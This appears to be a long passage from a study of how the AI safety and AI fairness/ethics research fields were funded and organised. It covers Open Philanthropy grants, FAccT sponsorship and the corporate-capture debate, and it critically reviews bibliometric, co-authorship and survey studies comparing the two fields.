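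Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, distributes the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from September 2016, FLI had helped to win over Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. FLI began making its own research grants in 2015, and Open Philanthropy was among its funders. In Frickel and Gross's theory, access to money is a condition of success, and here that access seems to have depended partly on persuading Karnofsky.

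The forum dataset puts Open Philanthropy's giving for technical AI safety at $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. Most of the money for 2016 and 2017 can be traced to grants in the records of Open Philanthropy and of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation:

| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | $5,555,550 |
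| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 |
| 2017 | FHI | $1,995,425 |
| 2017 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $403,890 |

The grants from 2016 add up to $6.09 million, or 93 per cent of the dataset's figure for that year. The smallest went to a group that studies the likely effects of human-level AI (Good Ventures, *AI Impacts — General Support*). The grants from 2017 add up to $36.1 million, or 84 per cent of that year's figure. They include funding for FHI (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017) and a grant for work with CHAI (Open Philanthropy, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*). Other grants could make up the difference. A passage that the Lifeboat Foundation (2016) reposted in October 2016 puts Open Philanthropy's total giving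 on AI risk to date at about $7.5 million. This provides a rough check on the dataset, which has $7.75 million for the whole of 2015 and 2016.

The dataset wrongly spreads CHAI's grant over two years; both the donor and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) say it covered five. A grant's length matters because yearly totals count the whole grant in the year it was awarded, however long the recipient has to spend it. Open Philanthropy (2017) planned to pay OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and MIRI's larger grant also covered three years. If MIRI received equal instalments, and FHI and the Berkeley initiative spent everything within a year, the four grants from 2017 provided about $13.6 million in their first year. That is still a large increase, but far less than $43.2 million.

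It is also doubtful that the OpenAI grant belongs in a total for safety research. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was then a non-profit that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI, according to Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended on this chance to influence OpenAI's approach. Without the grant, the total for 2017 falls to $13.2 million, about twice the total for 2016.

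The grant to CHAI is better evidence of an attempt to build a research field. Stuart Russell was to lead the new centre, and Open Philanthropy thought the centre could help with "establishing AI safety research as a field" and make it easier for researchers to learn about and work on the topic. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records another $11,955,246 from the same donor over five years, partly to train more students.

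The donor also judged which research was worth funding. In 2016 it saw value in MIRI's work but had "strong reservations" about its research agenda, so it gave MIRI $500,000 rather than a larger sum, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)*. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million, most of which MIRI expected to spend on salaries, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. MIRI's ability to hire another decision theory researcher therefore depended partly on one grantmaker's opinion of the subject.

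### Employers and sponsors of fairness research

Organisers of fairness research often had industry posts. Both chairs of the first AI Now symposium worked for technology companies, and Solon Barocas, who had co-organised the first FAT/ML workshop, later joined Microsoft Research. In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, which FAccT's executive committee had requested, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) found that 18 of the conference's 72 steering committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor it. Seven of those 18 were connected to Microsoft. Barocas declared his own conflict of interest in the review. Some of the people who did the early work on fairness were also connected to Microsoft, including Chouldechova, who divided her time between the company and a university.

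Industry staff have continued to help organise the conference. In 2024 Microsoft announced that it was supporting FAccT and that one of its researchers, Alexandra Olteanu, was program chair. FAccT's listed organisers for 2026 include a member of FATE, Microsoft's research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, and people from Google, Uber, many universities and the Data and Society Research Institute. This is poor evidence of who paid for the research in 2016, but it shows that the people running a leading conference included employees of the companies studied there.

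The FAccT conference thanked donors for "grants and unrestricted gifts" to its first meeting, held in 2018 under the name FAT\*. Its sponsors in 2019 were five companies (DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Spotify and Twitter) and six philanthropic organisations, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. In 2022 the conference raised $365,000 from sponsors. DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon and the foundation Luminate gave $75,000 each, and six smaller donors gave the rest. Companies contributed 71 per cent of the sponsorship and about a third of the conference's total income, which also included registration fees and a one-off contribution from the ACM.

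Microsoft gave only $5,000 that year, the least of any sponsor, although it had more people on the steering committee than any other company. A list of donations would therefore understate its influence.

FAccT, the main fairness conference, spent $786,500 on its 2022 meeting. CHAI, an AI safety centre, had earlier received a first grant worth $1.1 million a year. This doesn't mean that AI safety had more money overall, because CHAI's grant could pay for research, whereas the people who presented at FAccT had usually done their research while employed elsewhere. A proper comparison would have to include the share of every professor's and company scientist's salary that went on fairness, which no grant database records.

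### The charge of corporate capture

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argued in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that industry money had weakened the conference's ability to criticise industry. Their main example is a paper accepted in 2021 about Pymetrics, a company that sells a screening test for job applicants. Applicants do tasks that resemble IQ test questions, and a model scores how similar they are to people the employer already considers successful. Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and his colleagues checked whether the test complied with a rule in American employment guidelines. Under this rule, a hiring method may have an unlawful effect if it selects any group at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women must pass to meet the rule.

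The test met the standard. But Pymetrics had paid Wilson's team and chosen the criteria for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. Wilson was also on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. The reviewers may have known little of this, because they read submissions without the authors' names, and the conference did not yet require full funding disclosures at that stage. Young and colleagues add that the audit's narrow definition of fairness left out questions about employers' power over applicants. For example, a finding that the test passes enough women does little to help an applicant challenge her rejection.

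Wilson and his co-authors disclosed the funding and the limits on the audit in the published paper, and Young and colleagues accept that an unpaid team might have reached the same result. They doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the test had failed, which is plausible but still a guess. They also write that Pymetrics later used the paper's acceptance in its marketing, where it called the product "independently audited". The company page they cite is dated 13 May 2020, the year before the conference. It shows that Pymetrics advertised the audit, but not that it used FAccT's approval to do so.

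Young and colleagues base their broader argument on findings from medicine. Reviews of drug research have found that trials funded by a company are more likely to favour its product, even when the methods are sound, because researchers publish selectively and interpret results generously. Young and colleagues have no comparable count of FAccT papers. Apart from the Pymetrics case, their evidence consists of sponsor lists, committee memberships and receptions paid for by companies. This shows that companies had opportunities to influence the conference, but not how often they succeeded.

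At the 2020 FAccT conference in Barcelona, Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop outside the venue for a fair where activist groups ran tables and workshops. Young and colleagues call the fair FAccT's most successful effort so far to feature activists, but they also think it helped Google look radical. They wanted the conference itself to give activists a much larger place, hold open debates about its disagreements, and lead the ACM in setting up a registry of research funding. They disclose that one of them had recently interned at Microsoft Research and that they knew the founder of a Pymetrics competitor, which suggests that people in the field without such ties would have been hard to find.

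### Disclosure and sponsorship rules

The conference had begun to change its rules before that paper appeared in June 2022. In 2019, FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* warned that outside money raised "serious concerns" about independence. FAccT's rules for 2021 required sponsors to pay into a general fund and did not let them choose how the conference spent the money. The organisers also dropped Google as a supporter in 2021 while they revised the policy. Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* pointed out that they kept money from DeepMind, which had the same parent company.

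That year a group of members wrote to the executive committee about conflicts of interest. For 2022, FAccT introduced a vote that let the steering committee reject a sponsor, and promised a working group to review the policy. The committee turned down Google and Meta but accepted DeepMind again. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that such votes might punish only companies that had recently been in the news. They still advised against detailed criteria, which they thought would lead to legalistic disputes and make acceptance look more like an endorsement.

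FAccT also required authors to name the funders of their research from 2022, and announced more detailed disclosures, modelled on those in medical publishing, from 2023. Authors would then have to explain each employer's or funder's role in designing the study, collecting and analysing the data, preparing the manuscript and deciding to submit it. They would also have to list relevant financial interests from the previous 36 months. These disclosures appear in the final version of a paper but not in the anonymous manuscript, so they help readers more than reviewers. They would have added little in the Pymetrics case, since the authors had already disclosed the company's role. They would be more useful to someone comparing the findings of papers with and without company funding, as researchers have done in medicine.

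Members of the executive committee published their own FAccT (2022) disclosures in April. Barocas and Hildebrandt recommended extending the duty to disclose to the steering committee and barring anyone from voting on a sponsor that employed or funded them, or on its competitors. They also wanted to cap each sponsor's share of total sponsorship at 20 per cent and have registration fees cover the conference's essential costs. By their estimate, the fees would have fallen nearly $200,000 short in 2022. That figure seems to include $50,000 for invited speakers, whom they elsewhere treat as optional, and without it the gap is about $150,000.

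They also gave reasons to keep taking company money. It pays for travel grants and lower fees, which help students and people from poorer countries attend. If the conference relied on foundations instead, it might compete for funding with civil society groups that have no other source. Foundations are also not necessarily independent of industry, since many of them get their money from fortunes made there.

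The conference adopted some of this advice. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* now states that accepting a sponsor's support doesn't mean endorsing its values or actions. The organisers share the projected budget at a meeting during the conference and the final budget in an online chat group, although Barocas and Hildebrandt had wanted the budget published on the web. The policy doesn't limit any one sponsor's share of the funding. Members have also had more say in how the conference is run. A 2026 paper listed by MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, describes a process in which participants wrote statements about the conference's governance, voted on them and sent a report to the leadership.

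### How little most companies publish

Most companies that published AI research between 2010 and 2022 published none on responsible AI. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, compared about 680,000 peer-reviewed papers from companies that held AI patents with almost 5.3 million papers from 100 leading American universities, all from those years. They identified responsible AI papers in several ways, including keyword searches and a trained classifier. Among companies that had published any AI research, 34.5 per cent had also published on responsible AI.

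Leading companies published less responsible AI research than leading universities did, and much less than they published on conventional AI. A few companies matched elite universities in the amount they published. Leading companies were also less visible at responsible AI conferences than at general AI conferences, and their papers covered a narrower range of topics and gave less attention to moral and environmental questions. Ahmed and colleagues also examined over 32 million citations from patents to scientific papers and found that company patents rarely cited responsible AI research.

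These results don't contradict the charge of corporate capture, because a few large companies could have considerable influence over one conference while hundreds of other companies ignore the subject. But the remedies do conflict. Ahmed and colleagues want companies to take part more, so that they learn from academic research and expose their own work to outside scrutiny. More company papers might achieve that, but they might also worsen the problem Young and colleagues see, which is that companies already have too large a presence.

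Publications are an incomplete measure of what companies do. An engineer who finds that a hospital model ranks rural patients too low may correct it without writing a paper, and a product can benefit from research that its patent doesn't cite. Counting only peer-reviewed papers up to 2022 also leaves out many of the preprints and blog posts in which AI safety researchers publish. Ahmed and colleagues do count some safety work as responsible AI. Their examples of serious company research include Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles and Google DeepMind's plans for managing risks from advanced systems.

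### Would the same charge apply to AI safety?

Young and colleagues worry that researchers avoid questions their funders would dislike. AI safety researchers had similar reasons for caution. A researcher at CHAI or MIRI who said that Open Philanthropy's whole approach to AI risk was mistaken could have affected a large part of their organization's budget. Unlike Pymetrics, which paid for its own audit, Open Philanthropy had no AI product to defend. But a donor with no commercial interest can still narrow a field by funding the questions it finds convincing.

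MIRI's case provides some evidence both for and against donor influence. Open Philanthropy disliked MIRI's research agenda and gave less money because of it, which is a form of influence. But it still gave money, raised the amount a year later, and published its objections. MIRI's staff reviewed the text of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* before publication, so MIRI at least knew what the donor thought. For several years Open Philanthropy was more open about amounts than FAccT, which named its sponsors but did not disclose how much each had given.

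Safety researchers employed by AI laboratories face a conflict of interest similar to the one at FAccT. They may have access to systems that no university can study, but they may also find something that would delay a product, which gives their employer an interest in whether and how the finding is published. FAccT can require authors to explain an employer's role because it controls what goes into its proceedings, but nobody can require this for a blog post or a preprint.

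Some companies also funded both fields. DeepMind sponsored the fairness conference in 2019, 2021 and 2022, and its founders had sat on the scientific committee for FLI's meeting in Puerto Rico. OpenAI sponsored FAccT in 2021, four years after receiving the largest grant in the table above. These ties make it difficult to describe one field as funded by industry and the other by philanthropy.

Relying on a few donors is also risky because they may run out of money. According to the forum dataset, the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, had paid $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Some recipients had to return their grants. The dataset's compiler finds that governments overtook philanthropists as a source of new money around 2023, although this compares announced public budgets with grants already paid.

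### Timing and motive

The dates suggest that large grants strengthened AI safety but didn't start it. MIRI's agenda and FLI's first conference came more than a year and a half before CHAI's grant, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came two months before it. Fairness researchers had been holding workshops for over three years before the organizers of the first FAT\* thanked its donors. Salaries or smaller gifts that are harder to trace presumably supported the early work in both fields. A late grant doesn't prove that the field would have grown as much without it, because a donor may wait until there are qualified people to fund.

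It is harder to establish why a funder paid than when. At FAccT, $75,000 buys a sponsor eight free places, a mention in the opening and closing remarks, and access to the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. A company might pay to recruit fairness researchers, improve its reputation or learn from their work, and the financial records would look the same in each case. Open Philanthropy published reasons for its grants, but OpenAI's staff reviewed the explanation of the grant to OpenAI before publication, and the published reasons may not be the only ones.

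## What counts of papers and co-authors show

Publication counts date the rise of AI safety research to about 2015 or to 2023, depending on what the researchers counted as AI safety. Of four studies that count safety papers or compare them with ethics papers, only the oldest covers the years before and after 2016. The other three start in 2018 or 2020, so they can show how far apart the safety and ethics communities were by then, but not when either began.

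### Counts that go back before 2016

For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three databases for papers published between 1985 and 2019. They wrote 13 search queries on topics such as value alignment, safe exploration and fairness, and adjusted them until about 90 per cent of the results they sampled were relevant. They found a significant increase in research since 2015.

Most of the growth came from work on interpretability and explainability, which aims to make a system's decisions understandable to people. The query for explainability matches any paper containing "explainable" and either "AI", "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence", so an engineer who published an explainable machine learning model for predicting pump faults would count as an AI safety researcher even if she had never heard of the field. Topics closer to the research agendas of 2014 to 2016,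 such as reward hacking and whether people can interrupt a system, had few papers even by 2019. Juric and colleagues suggest that some organisations had chosen not to publish, and give the example of MIRI, which kept most of its work private for security reasons.

In one count of papers, AI ethics is a branch of AI safety, and the search query for it includes "friendly AI" and "existential risk". Yudkowsky's early work would count as ethics, while papers on algorithmic fairness would count as technical safety. By this definition, the number of AI ethics papers grew steadily from 2003 and much faster from 2010. Neither the ethics curve nor the technical safety curve tracks the responsible AI community or the AI safety community. The charts also don't adjust for the growth of AI research as a whole.

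Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI*, counted safety as part of responsible AI. They collected 17,799 AI papers whose titles or keywords contained a term such as "fair", "safety", "security" or "privacy". The yearly total rises from 2015, but the search covered only papers from 2015 onward, so it could not show an earlier rise. Their search term for discrimination also matches "discriminative", an ordinary technical word for models that tell categories apart.

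A smaller search by Zhang and colleagues is more useful for dating the name. They searched for the exact phrases "responsible AI" and "responsible artificial intelligence" and found 380 articles. The first mention was in 2015, and they found nothing earlier on Google Scholar. If the 2015 text used the phrase as a name, Tollon and Vallor were wrong to say that the label emerged in 2017. Academic research under the name only began in 2019 and increased sharply from 2021. This timing fits Tollon and Vallor's other claim, that companies made the label common, since Google and Microsoft published their principles before most of the academic work came out.

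### Who writes papers with whom

To study co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences, most of them general AI conferences. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those whose main topic was neither, which left 6,442. They classed the 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the other 609 as mixed. They scored each author using the same keywords and excluded authors with only one paper, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564.

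Their main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that are between people in the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on AI safety and have each written papers with the other two. Dev, Eva and Femi work on AI ethics and have done the same. Chloe and Dev have also written a paper together. That makes seven collaborations, six of them within a group, so homophily is 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

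The figure for each group is lower. The safety researchers have four links, three of them (75 per cent) with one another, and so do the ethics researchers. The link between Chloe and Dev is counted once in the overall figure but is included in both groups' figures. Roytburg and Miller found a similar pattern, with homophily of 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. These figures imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each.

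High homophily can arise without anyone preferring their own group. If 90 per cent of researchers worked on safety and everyone chose co-authors at random, 82 per cent of collaborations would be within a group (0.9² + 0.1²). To rule this out, Roytburg and Miller randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels 1,000 times while keeping the links between co-authors unchanged.

There are 20 ways to give three people in the small network a safety label and three an ethics label. The original labelling and the one with all labels swapped each produce 86 per cent. The other 18 produce 43 or 29 per cent, and the average across all 20 is 40. Random labelling would therefore give 86 per cent one time in ten, so six people are too few to prove much. With thousands of authors, the random results stay much closer to their average, which is about 50 per cent, judging by the percentages above. Roytburg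 and Miller report that 83.1 per cent is far too high to be chance (p well below 0.01).

The test rules out group size as the explanation, but not the way authors were labelled. Each author's label comes from their papers, and co-authors share papers. If Ana and Ben had written only two papers, both together, they would have the same score and the same label, even if they thought of themselves as working in different fields. Shuffling the labels removes this similarity along with any real preference, so the test cannot separate the two. Labels from another source would avoid the problem. Bo and colleagues, for instance, surveyed researchers about what they worked on.

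Roytburg and Miller also describe the collaborations within groups as being between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, but they cannot have labelled everyone that way. By their definition, a pure author has written only pure papers in one field, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, and homophily between them would be 100 per cent. The 17 links between the groups must involve authors with mixed scores, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to the field they leaned towards. Of the 4,564 authors, 51 per cent had a mixed score, which is hard to reconcile with a picture of two closed communities.

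They also claim that a few people keep the two fields connected. In the abstract, they attribute more than 85 per cent of the connections to 5 per cent of papers, but their results concern authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was 86.4 per cent. The shortest chains tend to run through people who have far more co-authors than others, however the researchers are grouped.

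When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the 88.1 per cent fell by 37 percentage points. It fell by 39 points in the networks with shuffled labels and by 59 in networks with randomly rewired links. These figures don't support their claim that these connections are also unusually fragile and break down much faster than in random networks when the leading authors are removed.

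The distances between authors are better evidence of separation, though the gap is modest. A chain of at most five links connects 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were assigned at random. It connects 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers, but only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, so they look more like a scattered community than a closed one.

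### How papers treat the other field

Two people can work in separate groups and still read each other's papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore looked at what the papers contain. Their language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 for engagement with the other field and for integration of both fields' concerns. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
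|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Four imaginary papers on the hospital's ranking model show the difference. A disengaged paper tests the model on patients with a new infection and doesn't discuss fairness research. A confrontational paper argues that worrying about future superintelligence distracts from the patients the hospital is failing now. A coexistence paper says that the hospital needs both a test on new infections and a fairness audit, because either kind of failure harms patients, but it doesn't discuss what the two fields disagree about. A bridging paper uses arguments from both fields to show that predicting days in hospital is both a badly specified objective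 and a source of unfair treatment.

Some of the 95.4 per cent of papers in the disengagement mode do mention the other field. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 75 per cent of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never refer to it. Another 21 per cent of ethics papers and 34 per cent of safety papers mention it but are still in the disengagement mode, often because they do so only in passing. Safety papers thus mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety, but ethics papers are over four times as likely to confront the other field.

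About a third of the bridging and confrontational papers deal with values, either through moral reasoning or through how a system learns what people want, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness against attacks, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers do, so some of the disengagement may just be specialisation.

The scoring is the weakest part of the study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures are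 not an independent check because the model's reasons had influenced the new scores.

They also checked only 100 disengaged papers, a sample that could easily miss an error rate of 2 per cent. That rate would mean nearly 70 misplaced papers, more than the critical bridging mode contains. Such errors would hardly change the finding that most papers are disengaged, but they could change the comparison between the rare modes.

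### Safety overtakes ethics

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) tracked both fields through 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. A language model classified each paper as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. A second model from the same family rechecked the 8,374 ethics and safety papers and removed those in which ethics or safety was only a side issue. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

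Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, and 2025 was the first year in which safety papers outnumbered them. Because the conferences nearly tripled in size, shares are a better guide to growth. Safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers, and ethics from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent. Most of the increase in safety's share came after 2023, when it was still 1.5 per cent, and it reached 4.0 per cent in 2024.

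Silva wanted to know whether the growing field dealt with harm to Black people. Only eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, and none names Black communities. This is partly because the classification rules assign most work on social bias in language models to ethics. Silva acknowledged this and added a measure that doesn't depend on the assigned field. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

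To test the labels, Silva had a model from another company relabel samples of the papers. The two models agreed well on which papers to keep at the first stage (kappa 0.89), but less on whether the field's concern was a main aim of the paper (kappa 0.46). The final counts depend on the second judgment.

A bigger problem is that the definition of safety favours recent work. Silva counts research on aligning, interpreting or securing "highly capable" systems as safety. A paper on tricking a large language model therefore counts as safety, while a paper on tricking an image classifier counts as reliability. As researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, the same kind of work moved from reliability to safety. Some of the increase from 34 to 1,282 reflects this change in what people were studying, but it is unclear how much.

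### What the definitions and venues decide

The three studies that sort papers by topic put the same subjects in different fields:

| Subject of the paper | Juric and colleagues | Roytburg and Miller | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic fairness | Safety (technical) | Ethics | Ethics |
| Existential risk from AI | Ethics, as a branch of safety | Safety | Safety |
| Robustness of an image classifier | Safety (technical) | Safety | Neither |
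| Privacy of personal data | Safety (technical) | Ethics | Ethics |

Silva measured the effect by matching 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. In the first round of sorting, 81.1 per cent of the papers they called ethics kept that label, compared with only 27.3 per cent of those they called safety. Most of the rest were labelled reliability or general machine learning, and 9.6 per cent were labelled ethics. Researchers seem to agree fairly well on what AI ethics is but much less on what AI safety is, so counts of safety papers are less reliable than counts of ethics papers.

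Keyword lists also affect how separate the fields look. Roytburg and Miller have "jailbreaking" on their safety list and "hate speech" on their ethics list. A paper on stopping users from jailbreaking a chatbot into producing hate speech counts as mixed if its abstract uses both terms, but as pure safety if it says "harmful content" instead of "hate speech". Choosing a different word for the same thing can therefore move an author from one field to the other, or out of both.

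The choice of venue matters just as much. FAccT and AIES are conferences for ethics research, so including them yields many ethics papers with little sorting. Using a keyword search and a language model, Roytburg and Miller kept 91 per cent of the FAccT papers but only 7 per cent of those from NeurIPS. AI safety has no equivalent conference, and neither they nor Silva included its preprints and blog posts. This may be why Silva found a total of only 28 papers on controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. These conferences alone could give the impression that AI safety researchers hardly study catastrophe.

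Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints, but all the ethics papers in their sample came from FAccT and AIES, and many of the safety papers came from organisations known for safety work. Researchers writing for specialists have less need to explain how their work relates to another field. A sample drawn from general conferences might contain more papers that address both ethics and safety, or more that address neither.

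Their starting dates limit what all three recent studies can show. The studies by Roytburg and Miller and by Silva begin in 2020. The ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined begin in 2018, when both of the conferences they came from first met, and the safety papers include at least one from 2017. If the two communities had worked closely together in 2016 and then stopped, these studies could show the same separation as if they had never worked together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did find that the wording of the two sets of papers has become more alike over the years, mainly because the wording of safety papers has moved towards that of ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform.

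To work out from publications when either field began, someone would have to apply the same definition to papers from well before 2016 onwards. The answer would again depend on the definition. Silva's gives 34 safety papers for 2020 but would probably give hardly any for 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out.

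## What interviews and first-hand accounts show

Members of the two fields can explain things that papers rarely record, such as why they avoided a method or felt out of place at a conference. But most of the people researchers have questioned joined after 2016, so accounts written at the time are more useful for the years when the fields took shape.

### Reports from two fairness meetings

Four days after the first FAT/ML workshop, Cathy O'Neil published her report of it on mathbabe. She was delighted to find people from law, computer science and policy exchanging ideas, but she had doubts about what technical work could achieve. Hanna Wallach wanted social scientists to work alongside machine learning specialists. O'Neil liked the idea but pointed out that finance, unlike the technology companies, had no tradition of employing social scientists, so they might not be there when an important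 model went into use.

Other talks raised the question of what a fairness researcher can prove. Anupam Datta and Michael Tschantz had created fake web users who differed only in sex, and found that Google showed the male users far more advertisements for jobs paying over $200,000, though the advertisers were mostly selling career coaching. Google changes its system constantly, so the same experiment might have given a different result an hour later, and O'Neil wondered in what sense the finding was real. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll described encrypted records that could prove an organisation had applied the same procedure to everyone, but O'Neil noted that such records would not make an unfair procedure fair.

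Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues proposed ranking people only against others in their own group. A mathematics department that wanted 40 per cent women could offer places to the top women and the top men separately. O'Neil recognised this as affirmative action and approved. Participants also discussed how to persuade politicians, and decided they needed stories about innocent people whom a model had harmed. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS gave them a famous case 17 months later.

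O'Neil missed the first two talks because of cancelled flights, and she admitted that within four days she couldn't remember everything from the panel she spoke on. People interviewed years later probably remember less.

By the first FAT\* conference in 2018, lawyers had a larger role. Benthall, in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, noticed that many of the committee chairs were law professors. He also saw a strong tendency towards the "mathematization of ethics", his term for researchers turning moral demands into formulas and calculating the trade-offs. He admired the effort but thought it had reached its limit, because definitions of fairness conflict and choosing among them is a political question that mathematics cannot settle.

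The sharpest disagreement Benthall described was about *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru proudly told the audience that some of the companies they had tested had since made their facial recognition more accurate for darker-skinned women. Some listeners considered this a victory, but others found it hard to celebrate an improvement in a technology for automated surveillance. Both groups accepted the measurements, so better ones would not have settled the disagreement.

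Benthall also observed that few papers criticised large technology companies directly, and that many dealt with software used by local governments. He suggested that the companies' power might be the reason. Another possible reason is access, since public bodies often have to release records.

### What FAccT's members complained about

In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues sorted 224 papers from the 2018 to 2021 conferences by topic and method, and used software to group them by vocabulary and by citations. They could therefore check impressions like Benthall's against the papers. They also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied.

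Fairness was a topic in 69 per cent of the papers, most of which dealt with unequal outcomes between groups. Accountability appeared in 26 per cent, mainly as technical audits and industry standards, with little on how a government might enforce rules. What Laufer and colleagues called long-term impact appeared in 17 per cent, where the most common subject was trust and disinformation. COMPAS had become a standard dataset, used in 17 per cent of the papers that relied on a ready-made one. Work in law, social science and ethics increased over the four years, so the conference was moving in the direction Benthall had wanted.

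The questionnaire revealed problems that the papers could not. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave FAccT 3.95 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for how its mix of reviewers had affected the quality of peer review. One complained that people read a handful of papers outside their own area and then thought they could contribute to it. Members also criticised the conference for not being inclusive enough and for its close ties to industry. When asked which other values FAccT should take up, respondents listed many, including safety, which suggests that at least some did not think the conference already covered it.

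Sixty volunteers out of 918 are a weak basis for describing a community. None of the 54 who stated their politics called themselves conservative or libertarian. The mailing list also left out people whose papers the conference had rejected, who had the most reason to complain about peer review. Laufer and colleagues disclosed that they were all on the political left, that three had sustained involvement in FAccT, and that they began the study convinced that the conference needed more varied topics and politics.

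Laufer and colleagues' automated analysis had a different weakness. They counted words from a dictionary that links vocabulary to moral values, and 18 per cent of the matches fell under respect for authority. These matches included "order" and "protect", which fairness researchers use constantly when they write about legally protected groups. Laufer and colleagues caught the error because they knew how researchers in the field write.

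*Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (Shin, 2020) describes other obstacles, as seen by an ordinary attendee who had been to all three FAT\* conferences. Shin welcomed the new tracks for law and social science, but speakers had only eight minutes each, and some computer scientists filled them with equations that much of the mixed audience presumably could not follow. He suggested giving everyone shared definitions and case studies beforehand. He also wanted more people from the companies that researchers criticised, whereas Laufer's respondents worried that industry was already too close.

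### How people come into AI safety

FLI's first conference was off the record, so reports like O'Neil's are harder to find for AI safety. In the main outside study, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton examined how the community gains members and produces knowledge. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they started in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund was giving out large sums. She had noticed a tightly knit group at AI events as a graduate student at Berkeley, and she wanted to see what the money would do for it.

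Ahmed and her co-authors argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas come from the study of existential risk, from effective altruism (a movement that directs money and careers to where its members calculate they will do the most good) and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. A talk announcement from Princeton CITP lists the four activities they analysed: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They did not study AI ethics in the same depth, so their work cannot show which of these practices are unique to AI safety.

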